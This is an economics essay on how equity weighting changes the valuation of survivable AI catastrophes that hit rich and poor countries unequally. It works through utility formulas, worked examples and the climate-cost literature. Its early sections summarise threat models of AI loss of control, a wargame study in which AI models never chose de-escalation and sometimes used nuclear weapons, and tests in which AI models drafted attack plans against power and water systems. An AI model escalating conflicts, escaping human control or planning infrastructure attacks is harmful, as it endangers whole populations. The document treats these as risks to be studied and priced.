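# Equity-weighted valuation of AI catastrophes short of extinction when countries suffer unequal damage

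## Disasters short of extinction and the choice between AI growth and risk

Equity weighting is a method for adding up losses across people with very different incomes. It counts a dollar lost by a poor person for more than a dollar lost by a rich one, because the poor person will miss it more. Economists know the method mainly from work on climate damage, and hardly anyone has applied it to artificial intelligence. Much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns human extinction, and the few analysts who value survivable disasters do so in unweighted dollars.

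In an illustrative world of 8 billion people, 1 billion live on $40,000 a year each, 4 billion on $8,000 and 3 billion on $2,000. Two possible AI disasters would each cost this world $3 trillion in a year. One would hit the richest billion, who would lose $3,000 each, or 7.5% of what they live on. The other would hit the poorest 3 billion, who would lose $1,000 each, or half of what they live on. The disasters rank equally by cost, which leaves open whether they are equally bad.

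Few people would say so. But working out how much worse the second one is requires a formal method, and the answer affects how much risk of disaster is worth accepting for the growth that AI could bring.

### What counts as a non-extinction catastrophe

A non-extinction catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that most of humanity survives, though incomes fall sharply and many people may die. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some humans survived.

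Irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, like extinction, are outcomes from which there is no way back. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. Under permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic means of regaining it. They might still be numerous, healthy and well off, so a sum of lost income, weighted or not, could come to zero. Permanent loss of human control therefore needs its own treatment and can't be counted as just a very large economic loss. Irreversible collapse is more of a borderline case. The survivors are poorer, but the loss never ends, so any estimate covering only a few bad years will miss most of it.

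Researchers who study loss of control over AI systems make a similar distinction. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, use "bounded" in their *Loss of Control Playbook* for harm that people can contain at some expense, and "strict" for harm that nobody can contain, chiefly extinction. The bounded category only loosely matches catastrophes short of extinction. It starts at about $1.4 billion of damage, so it includes a $3 billion theft from financial systems. It also requires that somebody has lost control of an AI, so it excludes a crash among trading programs that all work as designed, even though such a crash could ruin a great many people.

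### Three routes from AI to such a disaster

An economic collapse could start in the financial markets. Breeden (2026) described one mechanism in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England. Trading firms hand strategies to AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions on their own. If many agents respond alike to the same trigger, they amplify the swings of a market already under stress. Trouble can then cross borders through shared technology, the largest banks and common market infrastructure. Breeden raised the possibility of kill switches that would halt trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also said that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She did not estimate how likely or how deep a crash would be.

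A catastrophe can also develop more slowly, through lost wages. In the simulations of *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), rapid adoption of AI displaces workers and can cut demand to crisis levels. The depth of the slump depends on how quickly new tasks for people appear and on what governments do. Redistribution offsets the lost demand entirely if it is fast and large enough, which is reassuring mainly for countries whose governments can manage it.

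The evidence on war comes from games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced its intention and then privately chose an action from a scale running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and a rule that simulates accidents twice raised an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 to that level. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

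None of these models controlled real forces, and they may act more aggressively in a game with a winner than they would as advisers. But Payne notes that defence ministries are already exploring AI for crisis decisions. The pathway requires leaders under time pressure to take advice from systems that never recommend backing down, but it doesn't require AI to hold launch codes.

Of the possible routes to such a disaster, attacks on infrastructure have the most concrete evidence. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported on tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and had them work out the steps of an attack. Across 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three that Frenos placed at the frontier of capability succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9%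 of the time. Producing a plan is still some way short of causing a blackout, but industrial systems react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt a water supply.

In November 2026 Americans experienced a mild case of several systems failing close together, when Microsoft services went down for a day, regulators grounded flights nationwide for hours, and bank outages held up transactions. The episode is evidence of fragility but not of an AI attack. According to Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, officials found no evidence that the failures were connected or malicious, and they traced the flight stoppage to an upgrade of ageing equipment.

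### What these disasters cost in plain dollars

Stix and colleagues read 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They judged 12 of these concrete enough to put a monetary cost on. Four of the 12 end in extinction. The table gives the cost of extinction and the largest cost among the other eight scenarios.

| Outcome | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
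| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | Average of $600 trillion (value of lives) and $487 trillion (world wealth) |
| Pandemic on the scale of the Black Death | $120 trillion | Deaths of 25% to 35% of humanity, at $50,000 per life |
| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | A 15% fall in world output |
| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | Average of two estimates for COVID-19 |
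| Paralysis of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Losses from two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country |
| US–China conflict | $5.5 trillion | Average of 1% and 10% of world output |
| Long blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | Value of 5% to 15% of electricity demand over three months |

The extinction figure averages two quite different estimates. The first is the jurist Richard Posner's from 2004, which values each life at $50,000. The second is the value of everything the world owns, on the reasoning that all of it would be worthless with nobody left. The average is calculated correctly, but Posner's total of $600 trillion implies 12 billion lives, while the Playbook's own pandemic estimate assumes a world of about 8 billion. With 8 billion people, the lives come to $400 trillion and the average drops to about $444 trillion. A discrepancy like this is acceptable in a rough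 estimate, but it shows how uncertain the figure is even before equity weights are considered.

A bigger problem is that the price of economic dislocation counts only one year of losses. In the scenario it covers, by Critch and Russell, humanity has to shut down a self-running web of automated companies and lives with the consequences for decades. Stix and colleagues took the fall in world output over the first three years of the Great Depression, about 15%, and applied it to the world output of 2025, $111.3 trillion, which gives the stated $16.7 trillion. That is one year's shortfall at the bottom of the slump. Twenty years at the same depth, with no growth and no discounting, would come to $334 trillion, or more than 60% of the extinction figure. Counting a single year therefore accounts for most of the thirty-fold gap between the dislocation and extinction rows of the table. The Playbook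 itself calls the estimate extremely conservative.

The table doesn't show what any of these events would do to countries such as Bangladesh or Nigeria. Most of the literature sets its scenarios in the United States, and Stix and colleagues assumed an American location where none was clear. The blackout estimate covers only electricity sold in the US and the EU. The conflict estimate uses world output, but it counts only disrupted trade and leaves out the direct costs of fighting.

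The upper bound in the infrastructure row comes from Hurricane Maria, which did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's annual output. The lower bound comes from Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey. The Playbook scales Sandy's damage up to the whole United States and gets $1.28 trillion, or a little over 4% of output. Both storms closed ports, disrupted hospitals and knocked out power, but their proportional losses differed by a factor of about twenty. Proportional loss is the share of its consumption (or, as here, its output) that a place loses. The storms were not equally strong, so poverty can't explain the whole difference, but the dollar figure for a disaster depends on more than what was damaged.

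A world total hides this almost completely, because poor people have so few dollars to lose. In the illustrative three-group world, total consumption is $78 trillion. If the poorest 3 billion people lost nine tenths of their consumption and had to live on $200 a year, many of them would starve, but world consumption would fall by only 7%. That is less than half the drop that the Playbook uses, which is based on the Great Depression.

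### From dollars to expected utility

Economists work with consumption, which is what a person can spend or use in a year, and utility, which is a number for how well off that consumption makes the person. They usually assume diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A common version is log utility, in which utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so equal percentage losses count equally at every income. Falling from $2,000 to $1,000 is then as bad as falling from $40,000 to $20,000, although the second fall is twenty times larger in dollars.

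Log utility gives one answer to the opening question. A rich person who drops from $40,000 to $37,000 loses 0.078 units of utility. A poor person who drops from $2,000 to $1,000 loses 0.69, about nine times as much, and there are three times as many poor people, so the disaster in the poor countries comes out about 27 times worse. Losing a single dollar would reduce the poor person's utility 20 times as much as the rich person's. The per-dollar ratio is higher for large losses because each further dollar lost reduces utility more than the last. An equity weight expresses the same idea by multiplying dollar losses by a factor that grows as income falls. How fast that factor should grow is disputed, and the figure of 27 depends on assuming log utility.

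Disasters are also uncertain, so their expected value is calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of losing $3 trillion has an expected cost of $30 billion. Economists usually do this calculation in utility rather than dollars, which can change whether a risk seems worth taking. For example, a coin toss might either double or halve the consumption of someone on $40,000. Their average consumption would be $50,000, so the bet is attractive in dollars. With log utility, the gain from doubling equals the loss from halving, so the bet leaves expected utility unchanged.

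In a growth-versus-risk model, a planner decides for everyone whether to go ahead with AI, which may make everyone much richer or bring disaster. The acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of disaster at which the planner would still go ahead. Suppose that AI either doubles everyone's consumption or cuts it to a quarter. A planner who values every dollar equally would accept up to a 57% chance of the bad outcome, while one with log utility would accept up to a one-in-three chance.

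Most models of this kind published so far have a single representative person, and the disaster they consider is extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) assumes that everyone has the same consumption, gains equally from faster growth, and dies if things go wrong. The amount of risk its planner accepts depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. A short passage on inequality notes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. The poor in that passage differ from others in what they stand to gain, but are no more exposed to the disaster.

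Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise have a single benevolent planner weigh growth against the risk of extinction or another catastrophe after AI takes over. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they say the total risk is greater than their analysis allows for. Much of what could go wrong short of extinction would come from accidents or misuse.

Using a single representative person is a fair simplification for extinction, since a disaster that kills everyone leaves no survivors to compare. It fails when people survive. In the illustrative world, average consumption is $9,750 a year, and a $3 trillion loss reduces it by $375, or 3.8%. The representative person loses the same 3.8% whether the loss falls on the richest billion people or the poorest three billion.

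## How equity weights combine losses from rich and poor countries

An economist who wants to account for who bears a loss has to value each person's loss separately and then add up the values. Equity weights are a convenient way to do this.

### From a utility function to a weight

Most of the literature uses a family of utility functions with one adjustable number, η (the Greek letter eta):

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

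Here c is what a person consumes in a year. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists substitute the natural logarithm of c, which gives log utility. The quantity that matters for weighting is marginal utility, the utility of one more dollar. Differentiating u gives c^(−η), and differentiating the logarithm gives the same expression with η = 1. A dollar is therefore worth c^(−η) to a person who consumes c, and r^(−η) to a person at some reference income r. The equity weight is the ratio of the two:

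weight = (r / c)^η

Multiplying a small loss by this weight converts it into the loss that would hurt a person at the reference income equally.

The number η measures inequality aversion, or how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At η = 0 every weight is 1, so the weighted total equals the dollar total. At η = 1 a person with half another person's income gets twice the weight, and at η = 2 four times the weight. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007) point out in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* that as η grows without limit, only the poorest person's consumption matters, a position economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

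Mean consumption in the illustrative three-group world is $9,750 a year. With that mean as the reference and η = 1, a dollar lost by the richest billion people counts as 24 cents, a dollar lost by the middle group as $1.22, and a dollar lost by the poorest 3 billion as $4.88. At η = 2, the same losses count as 6 cents, $1.49 and $23.77.

### Three ways to lose $15.6 trillion

Suppose a disaster costs this illustrative world a fifth of one year's consumption, or $15.6 trillion. In pattern A, everyone loses 20% of their consumption. In pattern B the poor lose the largest share of theirs, and in pattern C the rich do. None of these patterns is a forecast. The table gives each group's proportional loss and the weighting ratio, which is the equity-weighted loss divided by the unweighted dollar loss.

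| Pattern | Rich (1 billion) | Middle (4 billion) | Poor (3 billion) | Ratio at η = 1 | Ratio at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 2.47 |
| B | 13% | 25% | 40% | 1.46 | 4.44 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 6.7% | 0.56 | 0.96 |

Pattern A has a ratio of exactly 1 at η = 1, whatever the incomes are. If a person consumes c and loses a share d of it, the loss in dollars is d × c. With η = 1 and the world mean m as the reference, the weight is m / c. The weighted loss is then (m / c) × d × c = m × d, which does not depend on the person's own income.

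Adding this up over everybody gives total world consumption multiplied by the average of d, with each person counting once. The plain dollar loss is also total consumption multiplied by an average of d, except that each person now counts in proportion to what they consume. Dividing one by the other leaves:

weighting ratio = population-average proportional loss / consumption-average proportional loss

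In pattern B, the population-weighted average loss is 29.1% and the consumption-weighted average is 20%, a ratio of 1.46. In pattern C, the population-weighted average is only 11.25%.

The two averages can differ only if proportional losses vary with income. Weighting raises the total if poorer people tend to lose a larger share of their consumption than richer people (strictly, if the covariance between consumption and proportional loss is negative), and lowers it if they tend to lose a smaller share. If a slump took the same percentage from everyone, the total loss would be the same with or without weights. Claims that equity weighting makes AI disasters worse therefore need evidence about what share of their consumption richer and poorer people would lose.

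That conclusion holds only at η = 1. At η = 2, an equal percentage loss hurts poorer people more, so pattern A has a ratio of 2.47 even though everyone loses the same share. The effect reverses when η is below 1, and at η = 0.7 pattern A has a ratio of 0.90.

### Losses too large for a fixed weight

All these ratios use weights calculated from incomes before the disaster. That is accurate for small losses, which climate economists, who developed the method, usually deal with. They ask what harm one more tonne of carbon dioxide does, and that barely changes anybody's income. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol warn that the approximation is likely to fail for larger changes. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, add that multiplying the harm from a single tonne by the number of tonnes understates the harm from a large quantity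 of emissions.

A fixed weight ignores that each further dollar lost does more harm than the last. Calculating utility before and after the loss, then converting the difference into dollars at the reference person's marginal utility, corrects this. With log utility, the correction replaces d in the weighted loss with −ln(1−d), which raises the figure from 0.20 to 0.22 for a 20% loss, from 0.40 to 0.51 for a 40% loss, and from 0.90 to 2.30 for a 90% loss. At η = 2, the replacement is d / (1−d), which is 9 for a 90% loss, so using a fixed weight would count only a tenth of the harm.

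Using full changes in utility, the weighting ratios of patterns A, B and C become 1.12, 1.76 and 0.62 at η = 1, and 3.08, 7.13 and 1.06 at η = 2. Some of the increase comes from the depth of the losses rather than from inequality. Pattern A rises above 1 at η = 1 because a 20% loss is deep enough that losing the last dollars reduces utility more than losing the first. Dividing by pattern A removes most of that effect, and B is then 1.58 times as bad as A at η = 1, compared with 1.46 with fixed weights. For the two $3 trillion disasters, fixed weights would have given a factor of 20 instead of 27.

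Fixed weights make the arithmetic easy to follow and are good enough for losses of around 10% or 20%, but not for a collapse.

### The reference income and the eightfold increase

Climate economists summarise damage with the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon*, Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated it with weights that US government guidance had just begun to allow. They used GIVE, one of three climate damage models behind the Environmental Protection Agency's official figure of $190 a tonne, and ran it with and without the weights, changing nothing else. The weights raised the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold with η = 1.4 and more than 25-fold with η = 2.

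The reference income behind those figures is the median income in the United States. More than 90% of the world's people have less than that, so almost everyone's losses get a weight above 1. A high reference income also raises the weights in the illustrative three-group world. With η = 1.4, changing the reference from the world mean to $40,000 raises pattern A's weighting ratio from 1.3 to 9.5, even though everyone loses the same 20%. The disaster and η are the same in both cases, but the unit changes from dollars as an average person feels them to dollars as a rich person does.

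Prest and colleagues liken the reference income to a choice of unit, which can't change whether a policy passes a cost-benefit analysis as long as the same weights apply to costs and benefits. A US reference is practical for a US regulator, because Americans pay for American emission cuts and their dollars need little adjustment. But the factor of eight combines the change of unit with the fact that climate change takes a larger share from poor countries, and only the latter reflects unequal damage.

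Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol give enough detail to separate them. They used FUND, a model with 16 world regions, and set η = 1. The table shows their results for one scenario of rapid economic growth, without discounting welfare merely because it comes later. The last column gives each figure divided by the unweighted one.

| Reference income | Dollars per tonne of carbon | Multiple of unweighted |
|---|---|---|
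| None (unweighted) | 26.3 | 1 |
| Japan and South Korea | 354.2 | 13.5 |
| United States | 269.4 | 10.2 |
| World average | 50.3 | 1.9 |
| South Asia | 4.4 | 0.17 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.4 | 0.13 |

The physical damage is the same in every row. The figure of 1.9 is the most informative about inequality, because with η = 1 and a world-average reference, the ratio would be close to 1 if every region lost the same share of its consumption. It suggests that the model's poorer regions lose a considerably larger share than its richer ones. Using sub-Saharan incomes as the reference makes the weighted figure smaller than the unweighted one, which could be misread as a reason to ignore losses in poor countries.

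Anthoff and colleagues worry that when weighted damage is expressed in world-average dollars, people will compare it with the unweighted cost of preventing it, as though the two were in the same unit. People could easily make the same mistake with AI by comparing the weighted cost of a disaster with unweighted income from AI growth.

Weights can change the sign of a result. In another of the FUND scenarios, with future welfare discounted at 3% a year, an extra tonne of carbon brings a net benefit of $2.40 without weights and a net cost of $2.50 with them (in US units). The sign changes because small damages in sub-Saharan Africa get very high weights and outweigh gains elsewhere. An AI boom that enriched some countries and ruined others could produce the same reversal.

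The effect of dividing the world more finely depends on how damage is shared within each region. When Anthoff and colleagues allowed for income differences between the countries inside each region, their figure in US units rose from $269 to $352. They gave everyone in a region the same dollar loss, which takes a larger share of income from poorer people. Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, gave everyone in a region the same percentage loss and found that income differences within regions hardly matter, and don't matter at all when η = 1. The ratio of 1 for pattern A is the same result for the whole world. The three-group world treats each group as uniform, so it too would understate the weighted loss if the poorest people within each group lost the largest shares of their income.

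### What value inequality aversion should have

Economists have tried to estimate η from how people handle risk, how they save, how steeply governments tax high incomes and how much rich countries give in aid, but their estimates differ. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says there is "no easy answer" to what the weights should be.

Prest and colleagues put typical values between 1 and 2. US officials reviewed the evidence on risk and time preferences in 2023 and chose 1.4. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, along with the 1.0 from an earlier edition of the Treasury's guidance, and still uses 1.0 to compare the present with the future.

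Estimates from foreign aid are lower. Anthoff and Emmerling cite Richard Tol's estimate of about 0.7 and consider a value of 1 or more hard to justify for inequality between countries. They therefore built a welfare function with two parameters, one for inequality between regions and one for inequality over time. With 0.7 between regions and 1.5 over time, weighting raised the social cost of carbon roughly 2.5-fold, from $15.70 to $41.20 in one model and from $3.00 to $7.60 in another, again with US income as the reference.

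Using a single η for everything is a problem in climate work because a higher value gives more weight to people in poor countries today but less to future generations, who will probably be richer. The social cost of carbon in the GIVE model therefore first falls and then rises as η increases. The lower weight on future generations matters little when a disaster's losses fall within a few years, so a valuation of AI disasters can concentrate on inequality between people alive at the same time.

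The relevant evidence for η depends on what η is meant to describe. If it describes how much a lost dollar hurts a poor person, choices about risk and saving are relevant because they show how individuals value money when they have more or less of it. Aid budgets show how much rich governments are willing to give up for foreigners. They might be a reasonable guide to what those governments would endorse, but they are a poor guide to how a loss affects someone in Malawi. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol similarly argue that it would be odd to copy the inequality aversion implicit in an unfair tax code. They add that measurement alone cannot settle the value of η, since how much society should care about inequality is partly an ethical question.

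With fixed weights and a world-mean reference, pattern B in the three-group world has a weighting ratio of 1.18 at η = 0.7, 1.46 at η = 1, 2.14 at η = 1.4 and 4.44 at η = 2. For the values of η that most of this evidence supports, a disaster that hits the poor hardest therefore counts for somewhat more than its dollar cost, or perhaps twice as much. Weighting multiplies the total by four or more only near the top of the range, around η = 2.

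### What governments do

Circular A-4, the US government's instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, first allowed income weights in November 2023. Agencies could choose whether to use them, but any agency that did had to apply them to all costs and benefits. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the 2023 version in February 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003. Under the older rules, as Prest and colleagues describe them, federal analyses often discussed distributional effects only in words, if at all. The eightfold increase is therefore the calculated effect of the 2023 method on the social cost of carbon, and no current US rule calls for that method.

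Britain still uses weights, but for domestic purposes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) sets the weight by dividing the national median household income by the affected group's median income and raising the result to the power 1.3. A pound counts about two and a half times as much for a household on half the median income as for one on the median. Analysts must show the weighted result next to the unweighted one. Appraisals normally cover only effects on UK society, so the guidance offers no standard way to weight a disaster's effects on Kenya or Bolivia.

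The British figures may soon change, though HM Treasury is free to decline the proposed changes. In an independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended in June 2026 a value of 1.25 for both welfare weights and discounting, instead of 1.3 for welfare weights and 1.0 for discounting. They also want the Treasury to rethink how it constructs the weights and whether they should vary over time.

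Germany's practice is closest to what valuing a global disaster would require. Prest and colleagues reported in 2024 that Germany's official social cost of carbon weights climate damage around the world relative to German incomes. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, was already using equity weights in 2007.

Domestic weights can still have a large effect. With the median as the reference, half the population has a weight above 1 and half below, but the average weight can exceed 1. Burlile and Maniloff (2024), in *Equity weighting increases valuations when using real-world data*, found this in a case relevant to US policy. Arithmetic explains at least part of the result. At η = 1, a person on half the median has a weight of 2 and a person on twice the median has a weight of 0.5, which average 1.25. Burlile and Maniloff also found that how an analyst divides the population into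 groups, known as the choice of unit, could turn a net benefit into a net cost.

Academic economists have meanwhile moved away from equity weighting. Zito Guerriero and colleagues reviewed a database of 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon. Almost 40% of those published between 2000 and 2005 used some form of equity weighting, compared with under 5% of those published between 2020 and 2025.

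### The case against weighting

Economists who leave the weights out often appeal to the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Analysts can then add up dollars and leave fairness to taxes and aid. Zito Guerriero and colleagues relate the economist Amartya Sen's reply that the criterion is unnecessary if the winners do pay, since everyone gains, and that if they don't, the criterion justifies harming some people because others benefit. Prest and colleagues observe that such payments are rare.

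Compensation would be especially hard to arrange after an AI disaster. In patterns A, B and C every group loses, so no group has gains it could use to compensate the others. The money would have to come from the growth that AI brought beforehand, for example through a fund that richer countries paid into in good years. Such a fund would be worth having, and poor countries would lose less once it had paid out. Weights could then apply to the losses that remain after compensation. It would be a mistake to leave out the weights because of payments that nobody has promised.

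A more practical version of the objection is that cash transfers help poor people more cheaply than designing every other policy to favour them. This is often right within a country, where a finance ministry can raise benefits instead of choosing a worse site for a bridge to help poor people. The objection is much less convincing between countries. Anthoff and Emmerling note that countries typically have institutions for redistribution, but larger groupings of countries typically don't.

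Some climate models separate efficiency from fairness by using Negishi weights, as William Nordhaus and Zili Yang did in 1996. These weights multiply each person's utility by c^η, which exactly cancels the differences in marginal utility, so one more dollar counts the same for everyone. At η = 1, the utility of a person on $40,000 counts 20 times as much as that of a person on $2,000. This keeps the model from recommending enormous transfers from rich countries to poor ones, which governments wouldn't make anyway, but it also means the model treats the existing distribution of income as if it needed no correction.

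Negishi weights also rank large losses strangely. Applied to full changes in log utility in the illustrative world, they give ratios of 1.12 for pattern A, 1.14 for B and 1.16 for C. Pattern C therefore ranks as slightly the worst of the three disasters, although it takes less than 7% from the poorest people, while B takes 40%.

The economist Arnold Harberger objected in 1978 that distributional weights would justify very wasteful projects. In the three-group world at η = 1, a planner would spend up to $20 of a rich person's money to get $1 to a poor person. At η = 2 the limit would be $400. One reply is that a planner who wanted to help the poor would look for a cheaper way to do it, and a project that wastes 95% of its budget would do less good than a cash payment. Another is that a weighted estimate of a disaster measures harm and doesn't by itself imply that anyone should spend money.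 But Harberger's objection does apply when the estimate is used as a reason to give up income from AI growth, much of which might go to rich countries. It is also a reason to be wary of high values of η, because many people who would accept a weight of 20 would hesitate at 400.

In the same year, James Mirrlees favoured weights for environmental harm but warned that they can conflict with the prices used in an analysis. Estimated values for things that nobody sells may already reflect how much people can afford to pay, so weighting them without checking could correct for income twice or not enough. This problem is minor for lost consumption but serious for deaths, whose money value usually depends on the victim's income.

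Perhaps the best argument for weighting is that economists already accept its central assumption when they compare people across time. Many discount future climate damage partly because later generations will be richer and will miss a dollar less. If that justifies giving less weight to a dollar lost by a rich person in 2100, it is hard to see why it doesn't justify the same for a rich person today. Zito Guerriero and colleagues document how often studies discount for this reason but don't weight losses between countries. Economists who take discount rates from market interest rates, as Nordhaus does, can do this consistently, because their approach doesn't rest on an ethical comparison between richer and poorer people. But those who derive the rate from diminishing marginal utility need some other reason to count a dollar lost in Malawi the same as a dollar lost in Switzerland.

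## Economic collapse: who loses how much

With η = 1, equity weights raise the cost of a slump only if poorer people lose a larger share of their consumption than richer people do. They usually do in floods and storms, but the record for global recessions is mixed. In the two worst slumps of this century, output initially fell further in rich countries than in poorer ones.

### From a lost dollar to a worse life

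Resilience is a country's ability to limit, absorb and recover from a loss. *Unbreakable* (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2017), a World Bank study, measures it in 117 countries for floods, windstorms, earthquakes and tsunamis. It traces how losses from a disaster reach households, and most of the steps have a counterpart in an economic slump.

How much a person loses depends first on exposure, because a disaster misses some people altogether. Poor people in Panama and Zimbabwe are over 50% more likely than the average person to be hit by a flood. In a slump, people are exposed if they depend on whatever has collapsed, and poverty can protect them from that. For example, a farmer in Niger who eats most of what she grows owns no technology shares and sells nothing to chip makers. The second factor is the direct loss. When a disaster strikes, poor people lose two to three times as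 large a share of their wealth as others do, partly because they live in flimsier houses and keep their savings in things like livestock.

A household's recovery depends on its savings and insurance. A household with savings can rebuild and keep eating normally, while one without may take a child out of school or stop seeing doctors, which can lower that child's income for life. Recovery also depends on public support, which often misses those who need it most. After floods and landslides in Nepal in 2011, only 6% of very poor people sought help from the government, compared with almost 90% of the well-off. Support can reduce losses when it does arrive. During the droughts of 2005 and 2011, Ethiopian farmers in a national safety-net programme had consumption losses 25% lower than those of other rural farmers.

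The last step is to account for recovery, because before any weighting, a 10% loss that lasts five years is as large in total as a 50% loss that lasts one. After Ethiopia's famine of 1984–85, most households with few assets needed a decade to rebuild their herds. GFDRR, a disaster-risk facility at the World Bank, estimates that stronger, faster and more inclusive recovery would cut well-being losses by an average of 59% in a selection of small island states.

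Hallegatte and colleagues put everything after the direct loss into one number:

resilience = asset losses / well-being losses

Well-being loss is the fall in national consumption that would do the same harm if everyone shared it perfectly. Resilience, the ratio of asset losses to well-being losses, averages 62% and ranges from 25% in Guatemala to 81% in Denmark. A dollar of property destroyed in Guatemala therefore does as much harm as a $4 fall in the country's consumption. Across the 117 countries, asset losses of $327 billion a year cause well-being losses of $520 billion. The poorest fifth of people bear 11% of the asset losses (about $36 billion) and 47% of the well-being losses (about $244 billion), so each dollar of property they lose causes nearly $7 of well-being loss. For everyone else, the figure is a little under $1.

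These results already account for poverty, because the conversion from consumption to well-being gives a lost dollar more weight when the person losing it is poor. Multiplying the $520 billion by equity weights would count income differences within countries twice. The measure leaves out deaths and injuries.

Another reason not to apply the storm numbers directly to an AI slump is that they probably overstate how well poor countries would cope with a global collapse. Hallegatte and colleagues point out that money from elsewhere, such as remittances, cushions a household against a local disaster. In a worldwide slump, the places that send the money suffer too. A man in Dubai who sends money home to Kerala may lose his job in the same month as his brother there, and aid donors will also be short of money. Storm data may also overstate how many poor people a financial crash would reach in its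 first months.

### The income elasticity of damage

A single number can describe how a loss divides between rich and poor. Suppose that a person with income y loses

loss = k × y^ξ

where k scales the losses to the right total. The exponent ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the income elasticity of damage. At ξ = 1 everyone loses the same percentage, at ξ = 0 everyone loses the same number of dollars, and at ξ = −1 the loss is inversely proportional to income. Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, give the example of two people on $4,000 and $40,000 who together lose 5%, or $2,200. The poorer one loses $200 at ξ = 1, $1,100 at ξ = 0 and $2,000 at ξ = −1, which is half of what that person has.

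The next table shows the formula's results for the illustrative three-group world. The total loss is $15.6 trillion in every row, and the last column gives the weighting ratio, using fixed weights.

| ξ | Rich (1 billion) | Middle (4 billion) | Poor (3 billion) | Ratio at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28% | 13% | 6% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 13% | 25% | 43% | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 26% | 59% | 1.80 |
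| 0 | 5% | 24% | 98% | 2.47 |

Pattern A, with equal percentage losses, is the row for ξ = 1. Pattern B, in which the poor lose the largest percentage, corresponds to a ξ of about 0.6. Pattern C, in which the rich lose the largest percentage, corresponds to about 1.5. The table has no row for ξ = −1 because each poor person would have to lose about $3,850 but has only $2,000. The formula suits moderate damage but fails in a collapse, because the poorest 3 billion people in this world have only $6 trillion between them. If a disaster costs more than that in a year, richer people must lose the rest.

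Dennig and colleagues tested how much the division of damage matters for climate policy. They took RICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy in 12 world regions, and split each region's population into fifths by income. They varied ξ within the regions and held the regional damage estimates, the discount rate and η (set at 2) fixed. At ξ = 1, the carbon price that maximized welfare was close to the one from RICE with no inequality inside regions. At ξ = 0, it was much higher.

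At ξ = −1, the price roughly matched what RICE gives under the assumptions of Nicholas Stern's review for the British government, which put far more weight on future losses than Nordhaus does. Changing who bears the damage, without changing how much weight the poor or the future receive, mattered about as much as switching between Nordhaus's and Stern's assumptions, which economists have debated for years. The effect shrinks as η falls and disappears at η = 0, where the prices are identical.

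The split also revealed losses that the regional averages had hidden. With no climate policy and ξ = −1, the poorest fifth of people in Africa, China and Europe eventually became poorer, although models of this kind usually show average consumption rising throughout.

Dennig and colleagues then tested whether redistribution could replace a higher carbon price. Lowering the price at ξ = 0 to Nordhaus's level would have required every region to tax consumption at 65% and divide the revenue equally among its residents. No transfer from the four richest regions to the other eight lowered the price that far, at least when everyone in the receiving regions got the same amount. This is discouraging for any plan to compensate poor countries for an AI disaster with equal payments funded by earlier growth.

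A low ξ doesn't always justify stricter prevention, because someone also has to pay for prevention. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) shows that, without transfers between countries, accounting for inequality can raise or lower the optimal carbon price, depending partly on whether rich or poor countries pay for cutting emissions. In simulations with RICE, accounting for inequality led to lower emissions.

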